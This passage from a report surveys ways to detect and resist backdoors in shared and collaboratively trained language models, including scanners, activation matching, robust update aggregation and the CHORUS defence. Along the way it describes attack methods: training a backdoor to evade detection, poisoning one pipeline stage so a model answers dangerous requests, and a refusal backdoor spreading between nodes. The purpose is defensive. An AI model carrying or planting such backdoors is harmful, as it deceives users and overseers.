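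Trigger inversion works backwards from a behaviour to the input that causes it. For an image classifier that recognises ten kinds of road sign, a program starts with a random patch for each kind, pastes it onto many pictures, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make the classifier more likely to report that sign. If one sign needs a far smaller patch than the other nine, that sign may be the target of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew, though it needs much more computing.

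This method is less suited to text because a program can't adjust a token gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. A language model also has no short list of possible answers to test one by one.

The search can also find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut as if someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. Users would want to know about these flaws, but a working trigger doesn't prove sabotage, and a hub that banned the contributor would often be punishing an honest mistake.

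The report calls traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because of their range of possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. Reese and colleagues also consider complete removal unsolved, since a defender who finds a backdoor can't be certain of removing all of it.

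### Making a model leak its own poison

Less than two weeks after that verdict, Microsoft researchers published a scanner designed for language models. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), extracts likely triggers from the model itself instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on three signs of a backdoor: the model tends to repeat the data used to poison it, the trigger changes how the model processes a prompt, and partial versions of the trigger often work.

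The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it generate text. With no question to answer, the model often produces text close to its fine-tuning examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs resembled the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones.

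Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across these outputs. It groups similar outputs, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and takes its candidates from the largest group.

It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

L(x) = average over the prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

The term A measures attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output, which drops sharply if the trigger forces one fixed response. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates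 with the lowest scores.

Finally, it compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates, and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough. For backdoors that produce a fixed response, the threshold is a change of more than 0.5 on a similarity scale over 24 simple questions. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, the candidate must at least double the share of insecure programs.

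Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, of which they had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Model | Weights | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
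| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

That is a recall of 88% for fixed responses and 83% for insecure code, with no sign that larger models are harder to scan. Most misses happened because the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings or not among the final ten. The scanner also beat two earlier methods on the same models. On Llama 3.1 it caught 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, which reconstructs the backdoor's response instead of its trigger, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the response in advance.

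The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms in a sample of 13 about one time in 18.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed responses, covers only language models, and may miss backdoors that developers use as fingerprints to recognise their own models. For Wren, it also matters that the final comparison requires some idea of what to measure, although the search for candidates requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. A backdoor that made Wren recommend one particular bank in varied wording might pass both of the existing comparisons. The test also covered only backdoors that came from fine-tuning and had a fixed string as their trigger. The scanner may do worse on a backdoor from pretraining, where the poisoned text is a tiny part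 of what the model could repeat. It also has no string to recover from a model like AISLE's, which responded to the project a file belonged to.

### When the trigger is a topic

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor of that sort in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their model, a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user simply mentions the books.

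The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was about Harry Potter or obsessive fans. It was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have set off the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which prompts the model differently. But the scanner's second step looks for strings that recur in many outputs, so it would discard anything that appeared once in 512.

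Their own method compares the suspect with a trusted model, called the anchor. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, known as activations. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Those prompts hardly ever come near the trigger, so the anchor picks up the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden one. They then give both models a new set of prompts and measure the remaining gap for each prompt x:

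s(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, summed over the layers

Here h stands for the activations at the end of the prompt. A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something its normal behaviour doesn't explain. A second version of the score treats the two lists as vectors and compares only their directions.

The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts was a real trigger. Another model turned romantic when users revealed that they were in distress, and its highest-ranking groups were about bereavement, illness and anxiety. A third pushed a political view only if the user both claimed a government job and asked about policy. The two halves of this trigger appeared high in the ranking, but in separate groups. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the actual triggers of all eight backdoored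 models. With the direction-based score, the gaps were 7 to 205 standard deviations above those for ordinary prompts.

An auditor would therefore get a useful hint without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. The test was somewhat generous because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include some. The method also needs a trigger with related topics. A random string has none, so nothing in an ordinary set of prompts leads to it, even though the gap is large when the string is present. Microsoft's scanner is strongest on random strings, so the two methods complement each other. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their score to the 512 generated texts, the one about Harry Potter ranked second.

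They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. It then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. Their conclusion that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it seems too optimistic. In the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, so someone reading only the top ten would miss it. A 48% success rate is enough for an attacker targeting an agent that meets the trigger many times a day.

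For a fine-tuned version of Wren, the obvious anchor is Wren itself. Open projects have an advantage here because anyone can download the original. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the anchor for two Qwen backdoors, the triggers stood out by only 3 to 4 standard deviations, down from 7 to 10. But a comparison finds only what has changed since the original. If someone had poisoned Wren's pretraining data, the fine-tuned version and the anchor would share the backdoor, so comparing them would not reveal it.

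### Scanning adapters

An adapter is the easiest contribution to compare with its base model because it consists entirely of changes to that model. Adapters also make up much of what people share. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *TokenScanner* that Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation models in June 2026 and found that over 70% were adapters. Their tool looks for words that an image-generation adapter responds to unusually strongly.

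The idea follows from how training works. Whenever the trigger word occurs in a training example, the program adjusts the adapter's weights partly in the direction of that word's internal representation. Over many examples, these adjustments add up to roughly

ΔW ≈ −η (Σ δᵢ) h̄ᵀ

where ΔW is the adapter's change to one table of weights, η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the error signal from example i, and h̄ is the average representation of the trigger word. Multiplying ΔW by the representation of some other word gives a large result only if that word resembles the trigger. TokenScanner does this for every token in the vocabulary, using four simple sentence templates. In adapters that also change the part of the model that reads the prompt, it measures how far each token's representation has moved. It then checks whether a few tokens stand out and compares the result with 200 harmless adapters.

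Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones that they assumed were harmless. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the public ones. The false-positive rate partly reflects their choice of threshold, which about a tenth of the reference adapters exceed. With a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 5.24%, but TokenScanner caught only 84.29% of the backdoored adapters. A scan took less than four seconds, not counting the time to load the model.

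The tool also lists the tokens that stand out. In 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, at least part of the trigger was among the top five, so a user can resolve a false alarm quickly by generating a few images with each of the five. The tests covered one family of image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and triggers made of particular words or characters. A backdoor in a language model adapter can be triggered by a whole situation, in which case no single token has to stand out.

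### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect prompts that set off the backdoor and prompts that don't, record the activations for both, and train the classifier to separate them. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that even probes trained on general pairs of contrasting statements, instead of real triggers, could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

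This makes probes useful for monitoring a running model, where a user's prompt may contain the trigger. Testing a contribution beforehand is harder, because a probe can detect a backdoor only when the model receives the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need a set of prompts that activates the backdoor, which testers don't have.

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view of a model's activations. It is a second network that learns to rewrite them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features correspond to things people can recognise, such as French text. If a feature became active only when the trigger was present, testers might be able to use it to identify the backdoor and switch it off.

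Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately included a harmless backdoor. Certain words make the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on versions with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, then looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests.

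They found features that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. On the best measure for the larger model, a single feature caught every triggered prompt with no false alarms. However, for this result they had trained the autoencoder on text in which 1% of the examples contained the trigger. When about 0.02% of the examples contained it, the best score for the French trigger was 0.946 out of 1, on a measure that combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

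Switching off features that detected the trigger rarely stopped the models from changing language, particularly when the features came from the attention or feed-forward parts of a layer. Features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, worked better. Switching off a selected set reduced French output by up to 79 percentage points, and strengthening one feature made the models continue up to 95% of untriggered prompts in French. The same approach worked poorly for German, which the models had seen little of. A defender who finds a feature that detects the trigger therefore can't assume that switching it off would make the model safe.

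Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger from the start, so their work shows more about how to study a known backdoor than how to find one. Their method is also harder to use on larger models, and the autoencoders they trained for a version with 24 billion weights did not reliably converge. Qin, Hua and colleagues started instead from a known harmful action and used activations to work out which topic or situation would cause it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

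### Public challenges

People can find a backdoor if they know it exists and have enough time. Jane Street, a trading firm, published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and challenged the public to find the triggers. Entrants received the full weights, online access to the models' answers and activations, and a smaller model to practise on. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* by zxsimon, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours for training. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1* describes how one entrant solved some of the models by analysing their weights, after prompting and activations had failed. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported in March that he had solved all three.

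A second challenge, in July 2026, targeted scanners. The security company Vulcora published seven models built from SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million weights. One demonstrated the backdoor openly, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offered a prize for the exact trigger that doubled daily up to $51,200, and the company committed cryptographically to the answer before the start. Vulcora said that every published scanner able to run on a language model had missed the backdoor. When it revealed the answer on 21 July, it said that the model with the secret trigger had been the least suspicious of the seven.

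A reader's comment on ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, the organiser's post about the contest, said that a scanner is worse than none if it ranks clean models as more suspicious than a backdoored one, because it gives people false confidence. That danger is real, but one hidden backdoor can't show that scanners are systematically wrong. A scanner that ranked the hidden model and the five decoys at random would rank at least one decoy as more suspicious than the hidden model five times out of six. Vulcora also promotes its own detection tools, so it has an interest in showing that others fail. Still, its explanation is plausible. It says that existing scanners look for the statistical traces that training leaves, and that its backdoor has none.

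Vulcora admitted that it couldn't recover such a trigger from the weights either. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found the same gap between flagging a model and finding its backdoor, on a benchmark that included one backdoor built to evade detection.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors are undetectable in principle, given standard cryptographic assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

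The first applies to any classifier that testers can only query. It relies on the assumption that secure digital signatures exist, as does most internet security. The attacker adds a step that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. Testers therefore cannot certify a model with any feasible number of queries if its weights and code remain hidden. Someone who can read the model might still notice the signature check.

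The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks. In one method, called random Fourier features, part of the network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker trains the model honestly but secretly draws the random numbers from a skewed distribution. A tester could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

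Neither result shows that the backdoors people actually plant in language models are undetectable. Developers train almost all the weights of a modern language model, so the proof about random numbers doesn't carry over directly. The attacker in these proofs also controls how the model is built, which someone who plants web pages or donates a dataset does not. The theorem does rule out a scanner that could certify whether any given model is clean. Microsoft's scanner catches backdoors because ordinary poisoning leaves the model with memorised examples and a trigger that still works when garbled. A more careful attacker could leave fewer of these traces.

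In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear function f, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). To avoid giving the model the input x, which may contain a trigger, the user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs looks random on its own, so it is very unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger. Repeating this with other values of r and combining the results corrects for occasional wrong answers.

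The guarantee depends on the task, not on the model, which the attacker may have designed. The paper covers tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear, polynomial or other mathematically simple function. Writing Breton and fixing code have no known structure of that kind. Rewording a prompt before it reaches the model is a rough equivalent of the paper's method. It could destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it would not change the topic, so a trigger based on topic could survive.

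### Too many alarms

Even a good scanner would struggle on a whole hub, because backdoored models are probably rare. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that any defence against arbitrary backdoors will produce many false positives, since a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Nobody knows how many of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public models carry a backdoor, but suppose 100 do. If attackers don't test their models against the scanner first, one with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 90 backdoored models and 32,700 clean ones.

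| False-positive rate | Models flagged | Backdoored models among them | Flags for each real find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 32,800 | 90 | 365 |
| 0.1% | about 3,360 | 90 | 37 |
| 0.01% | about 420 | 90 | 5 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, only one flag in 365 is right. If investigating each flagged model took a day, one expert would need about 150 years to check them all. At 0.01%, the work would take about two years. Showing that a scanner's false-positive rate is below 0.01% would require testing it on about 30,000 models known to be clean without a single false alarm, and Microsoft's test had 13 such models.

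Computing power is less of an obstacle. If activation matching took one graphics processor an hour per model, scanning the whole hub would take 3.27 million hours, or $6.5 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. About 92 processors running continuously could keep up with the hub's net growth of 2,200 repositories a day. Very large models would cost more to scan, but investigating false alarms would probably still cost more than the scanning.

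Scanning fewer models reduces the work, but it makes the flags more reliable only if backdoors are more common among the models scanned. If the hub scanned only its 10,000 most downloaded models, the scanner would flag about 100. If backdoors were as rare there as elsewhere, still only one flag in 365 would be right, and most likely none of the 10,000 would contain a backdoor. If 10 of the 100 backdoored models were among them, the scanner would catch nine and one flag in 12 would be right. Attackers who want many victims have a reason to target popular models. A hub could also start with models that have many descendants, such as the two fine-tunes from which all the later generations of IBM's Granite family came.

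A second scanner could check whatever the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the two together would find 81 of the 100 backdoored models and raise only 327 false alarms. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because a clean model with a natural trojan could set off both scanners. A scanner that reports a candidate trigger helps more, since a person can try the trigger in minutes instead of spending a day examining the model.

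The numbers are much better for a project that tests only what people offer it. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 adapters offered for Wren carried a backdoor. The same scanner, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would flag 28 adapters, 18 of them correctly. The maintainers could decline all 28 without investigating them, though two backdoored adapters would still get through.

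## Combining updates from untrusted machines

Wren's maintainers can reject a suspicious adapter and lose little. Rejecting a suspicious update is harder when volunteers train the model together, because every machine sends a new update each round and all later rounds build on the result.

In the simplest arrangement, every participant has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text for a while, then sends its changes to the weights as an update. The system averages the updates, everyone applies the average, and the next round begins. If the model is too large for one participant's computer, the project can split it into stages of a few consecutive layers each. Each machine then runs only its own stage and passes the results to a machine running the next stage.

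### Runs that anyone could join

Strangers have helped to pretrain at least three sizeable language models over the internet.

| Model | Published | Weights | Training text | Participants | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | May 2025 | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion tokens (estimate) | 15 updates used per round | One data-centre processor |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 | Eight top-end data-centre processors |
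| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 machines | Mostly consumer graphics cards |

In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Templar-1B, which was, to their knowledge, the first language model pretrained with no control over who took part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model 60 times as large, which scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B a standard model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

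Other projects chose their participants. Lidin and colleagues list two models trained this way, the 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1 from the company Prime Intellect and the 40-billion-weight Consilience from Nous Research's Psyche network. Prime Intellect later opened INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model from May 2025, to anyone with suitable hardware. However, those contributors did not send updates; they generated practice answers for the model to learn from.

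Organizers kept some control even in the open runs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis split its model into seven stages and let outsiders run only the middle five. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the updates. They used an ordinary weighted mean, which gives little protection against a malicious participant, so Pluralis relied instead on an admission service that verified each newcomer's software.

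### Why a plain average fails

Suppose five participants each propose a change to one of Wren's weights, and the proposals are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50. The mean is 10.8, more than nine times what any of the first four proposed. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 1.0. A single participant can move the mean by any amount. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, including deliberately harmful updates.

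The coordinate-wise median applies this idea to a whole model by taking the median separately for each weight. The trimmed mean drops the few highest and few lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value from each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average about 1.03. Both methods need a majority of participants to be honest, and the trimmed mean has to drop at least as many values from each end as there are attackers.

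Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. Suppose there are n updates, of which at most f come from attackers. Krum gives update vᵢ the score

s(i) = Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other updates vⱼ that are closest to vᵢ

and keeps the update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. With five updates and one attacker, the sum covers the two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, the updates of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the update of 50 scores about 4,792. Krum therefore picks 1.0. With 20 participants, it can tolerate up to eight attackers. These limits count accounts, so they mean little if one person can cheaply open nine.

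All three methods waste honest work. Krum uses one update and discards the other 19, although a variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best. The coordinate-wise median ignores anything that only a minority of participants have learned. If Wren had one volunteer with Breton text and 19 with English, the median could remove most of what the Breton text taught. The median also works poorly with the compression these runs depend on. To save bandwidth, Covenant-72B's participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 values. Unless they mostly sent the same ones, the median would be zero for nearly every weight and the model would hardly learn.

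Small deviations in the same direction can stay within the normal variation among honest updates and still add up over many rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in 2021 that defences can recover much of the lost protection by averaging each participant's updates over time, which cancels out random differences between honest participants and makes a steady push easier to see. They proved that training still converges under this method, as long as attackers are few enough and the honest participants have similar data. However, convergence only concerns overall performance, and a model that performs well can still have a backdoor.

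The large open runs used a simpler protection. Templar-1B's software scaled all updates to the same overall size before combining them, and Covenant-72B's scaled them relative to the median size. In the example, this would shrink the 50 to about 1. Lidin and colleagues chose scaling because many of the more sophisticated methods slow training or add a lot of computation. They report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of bad updates in practice and did no harm in simulations where everyone was honest. Scaling limits how far one participant can move the model in a round, but the participant can still choose the direction.

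### Scoring each update with Gauntlet

Templar-1B and Covenant-72B were also trained with a system that tested updates before including them. The system, called Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. A validator, which is a computer with its own copy of the model, carries out the tests.

In each round, participants have a short time to upload their updates. The validator first runs quick checks on many of them, looking for updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format. It also compares a few weights from each participant's copy of the model with its own to see whether the copy is out of date.

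It then tests a few randomly chosen participants more thoroughly, five per round for Templar-1B. It applies each update to its own copy of the model and computes

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current weights, Δ is the update, and D is a random sample of training text. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts that text, and β sets the size of the validator's step. A positive score means the update made the model better at predicting the text.

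These scores vary from round to round, even when a participant changes nothing. The order of participants within a round is more stable, so the validator ranks the five and updates an ongoing rating for each, much like a chess rating. In a simulation, the ratings soon distinguished a participant who trained on twice as much text from an ordinary one, and identified another whose model was three steps out of date.

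A lazy participant could still get a good rating by copying someone else's update. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns everyone a different portion of text for the round, and the validator tests the update on both that portion and a random one. It keeps a running value μ for each participant:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less, and γ sets how slowly μ changes. Someone who has trained on the assigned text usually gets +1, so μ rises. A copied update has no advantage on the copier's assigned text, so μ stays near zero. The same test catches a person who uploads one update from two accounts, because the accounts are assigned different text. Each failed quick check also cuts μ by a quarter, so five failures in a row remove about three quarters of it.

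The participant's final score is μ multiplied by the rating. For Templar-1B, the average gave equal weight to the 15 highest scorers and no weight to anyone else. Payment rose with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score. If the lowest score were zero, one account scoring 10 would earn ten times as much as ten accounts scoring 1 each would earn together, which discourages people from splitting computing power among fake identities.

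Templar-1B performed about as well as a conventionally trained model of similar size, scoring 59.2% on a test of easy science questions compared with 58.9%. It also learned faster in the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that the payments led people to train on extra text. In the Covenant run, an average of 24.4 participants sent updates each round, and the validator included an average of 16.9. Nearly a third of the updates went unused, but some of those came from slow or faulty machines, and the run never used more than 20 updates in a round.

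Gauntlet rewards updates that improve predictions on ordinary text, and a backdoored update can do that too. The validator's samples are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and there is no obvious reason why loss on random web text would reveal more. Participants may also add their own data, and a validator can't tell from a good update what else went into it. Lidin and colleagues did not test backdoors, but they acknowledge that their system can miss malicious behaviour and that a harmful update may get into the average before its sender's score falls.

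Testing five participants per round would also mean testing each one less often in a larger project. With 1,000 participants, each would wait an average of 200 rounds between tests, or nearly three days at Covenant-72B's pace of about 21 minutes a round. More validators could share the work, but someone would have to pay for their processors.

An attacker who controls the validator can bypass all of these tests. Bittensor has several validators, which must put tokens at risk, but for simplicity the one with the most tokens at stake chose the 15 updates that everyone used for Templar-1B, so taking over that one machine would have been enough.

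A dispute in April 2026 showed how much such a network can depend on a few people. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-weight model, left Bittensor and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised network. Steeves denied suspending payments to the company's projects but did not address the broader accusation, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

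### One malicious stage in a split model

Median, trimmed mean and Krum all compare several versions of the same update, so they don't work when only one machine runs a particular stage of a split model.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who controls a single stage could plant a backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer dangerous requests whenever a trigger was present. They split Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, into four stages of four layers and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage and could not read the prompts, see the model's answers or change the training data. The attacker prepared a compromised version of that stage in advance and blended it in during training.

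With the trigger, the model gave unsafe answers to 94% of the dangerous requests, apparently with one attempt at each. The model was not very safe to begin with, since ordinary fine-tuning on the finance data led to unsafe answers 20% of the time. The team then trained the backdoored model to refuse dangerous requests, as a careful project might do before release. The backdoor still worked in just over 60% of cases, though the same training erased a cruder backdoor.

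The loss on the finance task hardly changed during the attack, so a project that watched only its training curves would have missed it. The attacker needed to know the base model and how the project had split it, but an open project publishes its base model and may well publish how it is split. Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model and left defences to future work.

Outsiders in the Pluralis run were in the same kind of position as the attacker in the experiment, since they could run only middle stages. However, several machines ran each stage and regularly averaged their weights, including with machines that belonged to Pluralis. Averaging would probably dilute a change made by one machine, whereas the attacker in the experiment had the only copy of its stage. A project could also have a second machine repeat part of each participant's work to check that the participant did the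 computation they claimed, though this requires more computing.

### Neighbours that test each other's adapters

Some groups want to fine-tune a model together without a central server or validator. Hospitals, for example, may be unable to pool their records but willing to share adapters trained on them. Each participant, or node, sends its adapter to a few neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. A backdoor can then spread through nodes whose own training data contains no poisoned examples.

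*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor attack in a network of 16 nodes, each with three neighbours, over 24 rounds. One node trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Its neighbours behaved almost normally for about ten rounds, so a group that tested its adapters only in that period would have found little wrong. In the last three rounds, the neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of triggered requests, depending on the model and dataset, when each request was tried once.

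The team's defence, CHORUS, has every node test the adapters it receives before averaging them. It uses two tests.

The first relies on language models' tendency to imitate examples in their prompt. The node shows the adapter a few example conversations, one of which pairs an arbitrary word with a refusal, and then makes a harmless request containing that word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. The node repeats this with 30 prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them. All the nodes that received the same adapter share their results and reject it if most of them flagged it.

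The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The nodes prompt the adapter without showing it any refusal, collect phrases that keep recurring in its answers, and pool them. For each phrase y, a node measures how much more likely the adapter becomes to produce y after seeing it in an example. It calls this increase Δ and compares it with the increase for its own adapter:

r(y) = Δ(received adapter, y) / Δ(own adapter, y)

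An adapter that has never learned the phrase becomes much more likely to produce it, so r is usually near 1. One that has memorised the phrase was already likely to produce it, so r is near 0. The node discards stock phrases that every adapter has learned, then rejects the adapter if r is below 0.1 for any remaining phrase.

Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, an earlier defence that rejects updates whose direction differs too much from the others'. They adapted AlignIns to work without a server. Each result is an average of three runs, and the attack success rates cover the attacker's neighbours in the last three rounds.

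| Model and dataset | Attack success, no defence | AlignIns: recall | AlignIns: false-positive rate | CHORUS: recall | CHORUS: false-positive rate | Attack success with CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 75.0% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 92.1% | 34.3% | 100% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 96.8% | 35.0% | 100% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
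| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 96.3% | 35.7% | 100% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

CHORUS rejected every backdoored adapter in every round. The small attack success rates that remain are about what a clean model would show, because a clean model also occasionally refuses a request. AlignIns has so many false positives partly because one of the three adapters always differs most from the middle one, even when none of them is backdoored.

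CHORUS needed both tests to do this. In the table's first setting, the first test alone caught 90.3% of the backdoored adapters, and the second alone caught 91.8%. The first test works from the start but weakens as the attacker's adapter memorises its refusal more firmly. The second needs a few rounds to collect phrases.

The team also checked whether Microsoft's scanner could have helped, since it depends on models repeating the data used to poison them. They trained an adapter with 30% poisoned data, which should have made such leaks likely, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output. The scanner's good results in Microsoft's tests may therefore not carry over to every kind of fine-tuning.

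The main drawback of CHORUS is slower training, which took 3.0 to 4.1 times as long as without it. At that rate, a ten-minute round would take 30 to 41 minutes. The extra messages added only 404 bytes per update, compared with about 80 megabytes for the adapter itself. Because each node tests only its own neighbours, the work per node does not have to grow as the network does.

The defence assumes that most of each node's neighbours are honest. If a node has three neighbours, two attackers among them break that assumption. If a fifth of the nodes in a large network were malicious and neighbours were assigned at random, about 10% of nodes would have mostly malicious neighbours. Giving each node nine neighbours would reduce this to about 2%, but each node would have to test three times as many adapters. In a permissionless network, the attacker could add more identities. CHORUS is better suited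 to a group of known organisations, one of which might be dishonest or hacked.

Biswas and colleagues tested up to three attackers among the 16 nodes, but placed them so that no honest node had more than one as a neighbour. They also tested an attacker who had trained an adapter to pass the first test. It could do so by round 15, but the second test still detected it. They report no tests of an attacker who had trained against both. On other tasks, the second test could easily wrongly reject honest adapters, since its cut-off is a ratio of 0.1 and the lowest ratio for an honest adapter in this study was 0.110.

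A more basic limit is that CHORUS looks for refusals. The first test counts them, and the second depends on the backdoor producing a fixed phrase. A backdoor that made Wren leave out a security check would produce different code each time, and neither test was designed to detect that. The tests also require an adapter that the node can load and prompt. A node in a split model receives only the numbers another stage has computed, so it could not use CHORUS to detect the attack on the four-stage Llama model.

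## Proving how a model was made

Another way to judge an update or a finished model is to check how its maker produced it. If Wren's maintainers could confirm that a set of weights came from the published code and data alone, they would know that nobody had secretly added training text. Software users face a similar problem, because most install programs that someone else has compiled (translated from readable source code into machine instructions).

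### Rebuilding software to check it

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same output, bit for bit. People who don't trust one another can then build the program separately and compare hashes. If an attacker has tampered with the official copy, its hash will differ from theirs.

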